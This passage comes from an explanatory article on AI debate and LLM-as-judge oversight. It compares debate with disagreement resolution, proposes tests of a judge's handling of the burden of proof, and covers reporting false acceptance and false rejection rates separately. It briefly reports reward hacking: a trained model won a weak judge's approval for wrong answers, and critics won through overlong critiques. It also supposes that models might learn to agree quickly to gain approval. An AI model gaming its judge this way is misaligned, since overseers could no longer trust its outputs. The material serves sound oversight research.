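For a judge who can only guess, q is 0.5. When the models fail to agree in 4% of cases, the conversation does better than debate if they agree on the right answer in more than 48% of all cases.

Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of models on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two had initially disagreed and one was right. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B served as judges. Averaged over 12 comparisons, accuracy was:

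| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the judge would have done slightly better by always following the better adviser in each pair, which was the same model on all three sets of questions. With stronger judges, debate had a small advantage over the conversation.

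The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also did very little judging, accepting the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. This is sensible if the models are right, but sometimes they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". No burden rule can help then, because no model is left to object. The method assumes that the models are honest, and Jiang and colleagues did not train models with it. Models rewarded for the judge's approval might learn that agreeing quickly is the easiest way to get it.

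The two methods could be combined. In the wage case, the systems might first discuss all 100 steps and drop the objections that both consider mistaken, then debate what remains, perhaps the choice of comparison group. If they agree about everything, the judge should treat their agreement like any other search that found no flaw.

### Five tests for a judge

Developers can test a judge on wage analyses that experts have already checked, half of them sound and half with a serious error. They could prepare a full debate about each analysis, change one thing in it, and see whether the verdict changes as it should.

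Testers should first show the judge each unchanged debate twice, since some judges give different verdicts on the same debate. If a judge changes 6% of its verdicts on a second reading and 15% when the sides speak in the opposite order, the order accounts for only about 9 percentage points.

| Test | Burden rule it tests | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the sides | Speaking first does not add to a side's burden | The verdict follows the position in the debate instead of the answer |
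| Insert a false objection | A critic who asserts a flaw must support the assertion | The judge rejects a sound analysis without checking the objection |
| Insert a real flaw | The proponent must prove its conclusion to the required standard | The judge accepts the flawed analysis |
| Add true but irrelevant steps | Only steps that support the conclusion help to meet the burden | The longer argument gains or loses support |
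| Remove the critic | The proponent keeps its burden when nobody objects | The judge accepts almost everything |

**Swapping the sides** suits debates in which each system defends an assigned answer. The speeches stay the same, but the case for "no effect" now comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight AI judges. When two answers switched places, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

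Developers can also keep the debate the same and switch the burden of proof in the judge's instructions, so that the critic has to prove that wages did not rise. A judge who follows the rule should then decide more of the close cases for the proponent and decide the clear ones as before. If no verdict changes, even in close cases, the judge is probably ignoring the burden. If clear cases change too, the judge is giving it too much weight.

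**One test is to insert a false objection.** For example, the critic might say that the merge at step 40 dropped 400 workers when the row count shows that it dropped none. The objection should come in a short version and a detailed one, because *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that detailed reasoning made models more likely to accept a rebuttal even when its conclusion was wrong. Models also accepted the rebuttal more often when it came as a user's follow-up message than when they saw both answers side by side. If a judge fails only when the objection comes as a follow-up message, developers may be able to fix the problem by presenting the two speeches together.

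Developers can test a judge by inserting a real flaw into an analysis. They should rerun the analysis to make sure that the flaw overturns the conclusion, then prepare one debate in which the critic points out the flaw and another in which the critic misses it. A judge who accepts the analysis in the first debate has ignored a good objection. If the judge accepts it only in the second, the critic may be the weaker part of the system.

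The flaws should include missing steps as well as false ones. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), the largest judge objected to 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact, but to only 4.7% of those with a necessary step deleted and 2.0% of intact ones. The judge had to decide whether the answer followed, so it could reasonably pass a solution with an obvious gap. But if the rules require the proponent to write out every step, the judge needs instructions to check for missing steps.

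**Adding true but irrelevant steps.** *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) gives a useful recipe for such steps. Each must be true, fit the surrounding text, leave all the numbers and assumptions unchanged, and contribute nothing to the solution. For the wage analysis, one might be "The file lists workers alphabetically, which does not affect their average wage." Developers should pad the proponent's case in one version and the critic's in another. A judge can fail by mistaking length for support or by treating each extra step as another way for the conclusion to be wrong.

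One test is to **remove the critic** and show the judge the same analyses without objections. Elasky and colleagues' experiments suggest that a good critic mainly prevents false acceptances, so removing it should increase them. If nothing changes, either the critic adds nothing or the judge isn't using its objections. Another version of the test could include a critic that reports that it searched and found no flaw. The judge should then trust the analysis more than if nobody had searched, by an amount that depends on the critic's detection rate.

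### Reporting the two errors separately

A single accuracy figure can hide a judge who ignores the debate. The numbers in this table are invented. Three judges each decide 100 cases, in which 80 analyses are sound and 20 are flawed:

| Judge (invented figures) | Overall accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the proponent | 80% | 20 of 20 flawed (100%) | 0 of 80 sound (0%) |
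| Weighs the arguments | 80% | 4 of 20 flawed (20%) | 16 of 80 sound (20%) |
| Always sides with the critic | 20% | 0 of 20 flawed (0%) | 80 of 80 sound (100%) |

The first two judges have the same accuracy, although one of them could reach its verdicts without reading anything. If half the analyses were sound and half were flawed, both one-sided judges would score 50% and the careful judge would still score 80%.

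Something very similar happens with real judges. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 AI models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right in about 91% of cases (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), while a judge that accepted everything would be right in 92.5%. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four models judged it invalid raised this to 30.9%.

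Developers also need both error rates to interpret a judge's verdicts on new analyses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the case of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of the wage analyses are sound, this judge will accept 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them, which makes the proponent look better than it is. If 95% are sound, it will accept only 87%. The true share can be recovered from

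share sound = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

In the first case, this gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5. The correction works only if the judge's error rates on the new analyses are the same as in the test.

The examples in a judge's instructions can change these rates. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), AI judges assessed answers to questions about videos after seeing a few worked examples. When most of the examples ended in acceptance, the judges accepted 86.0% of answers in one set and 83.0% in another, respectively 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than people did. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. Someone who illustrates a burden rule mainly with cases the proponent wins could therefore make acceptance the default verdict without meaning to.

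Training can change the error rates too, because debaters learn what sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But in early runs with no length limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic less room to explain itself.

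Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four possible outcomes. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented table, the careful judge scores 0.51, and the two one-sided judges score 0 by convention. Developers can see from a falling coefficient that the judge is getting worse, but not which side is benefiting. They should therefore also track both error rates, using new debates between the current versions of the debaters.
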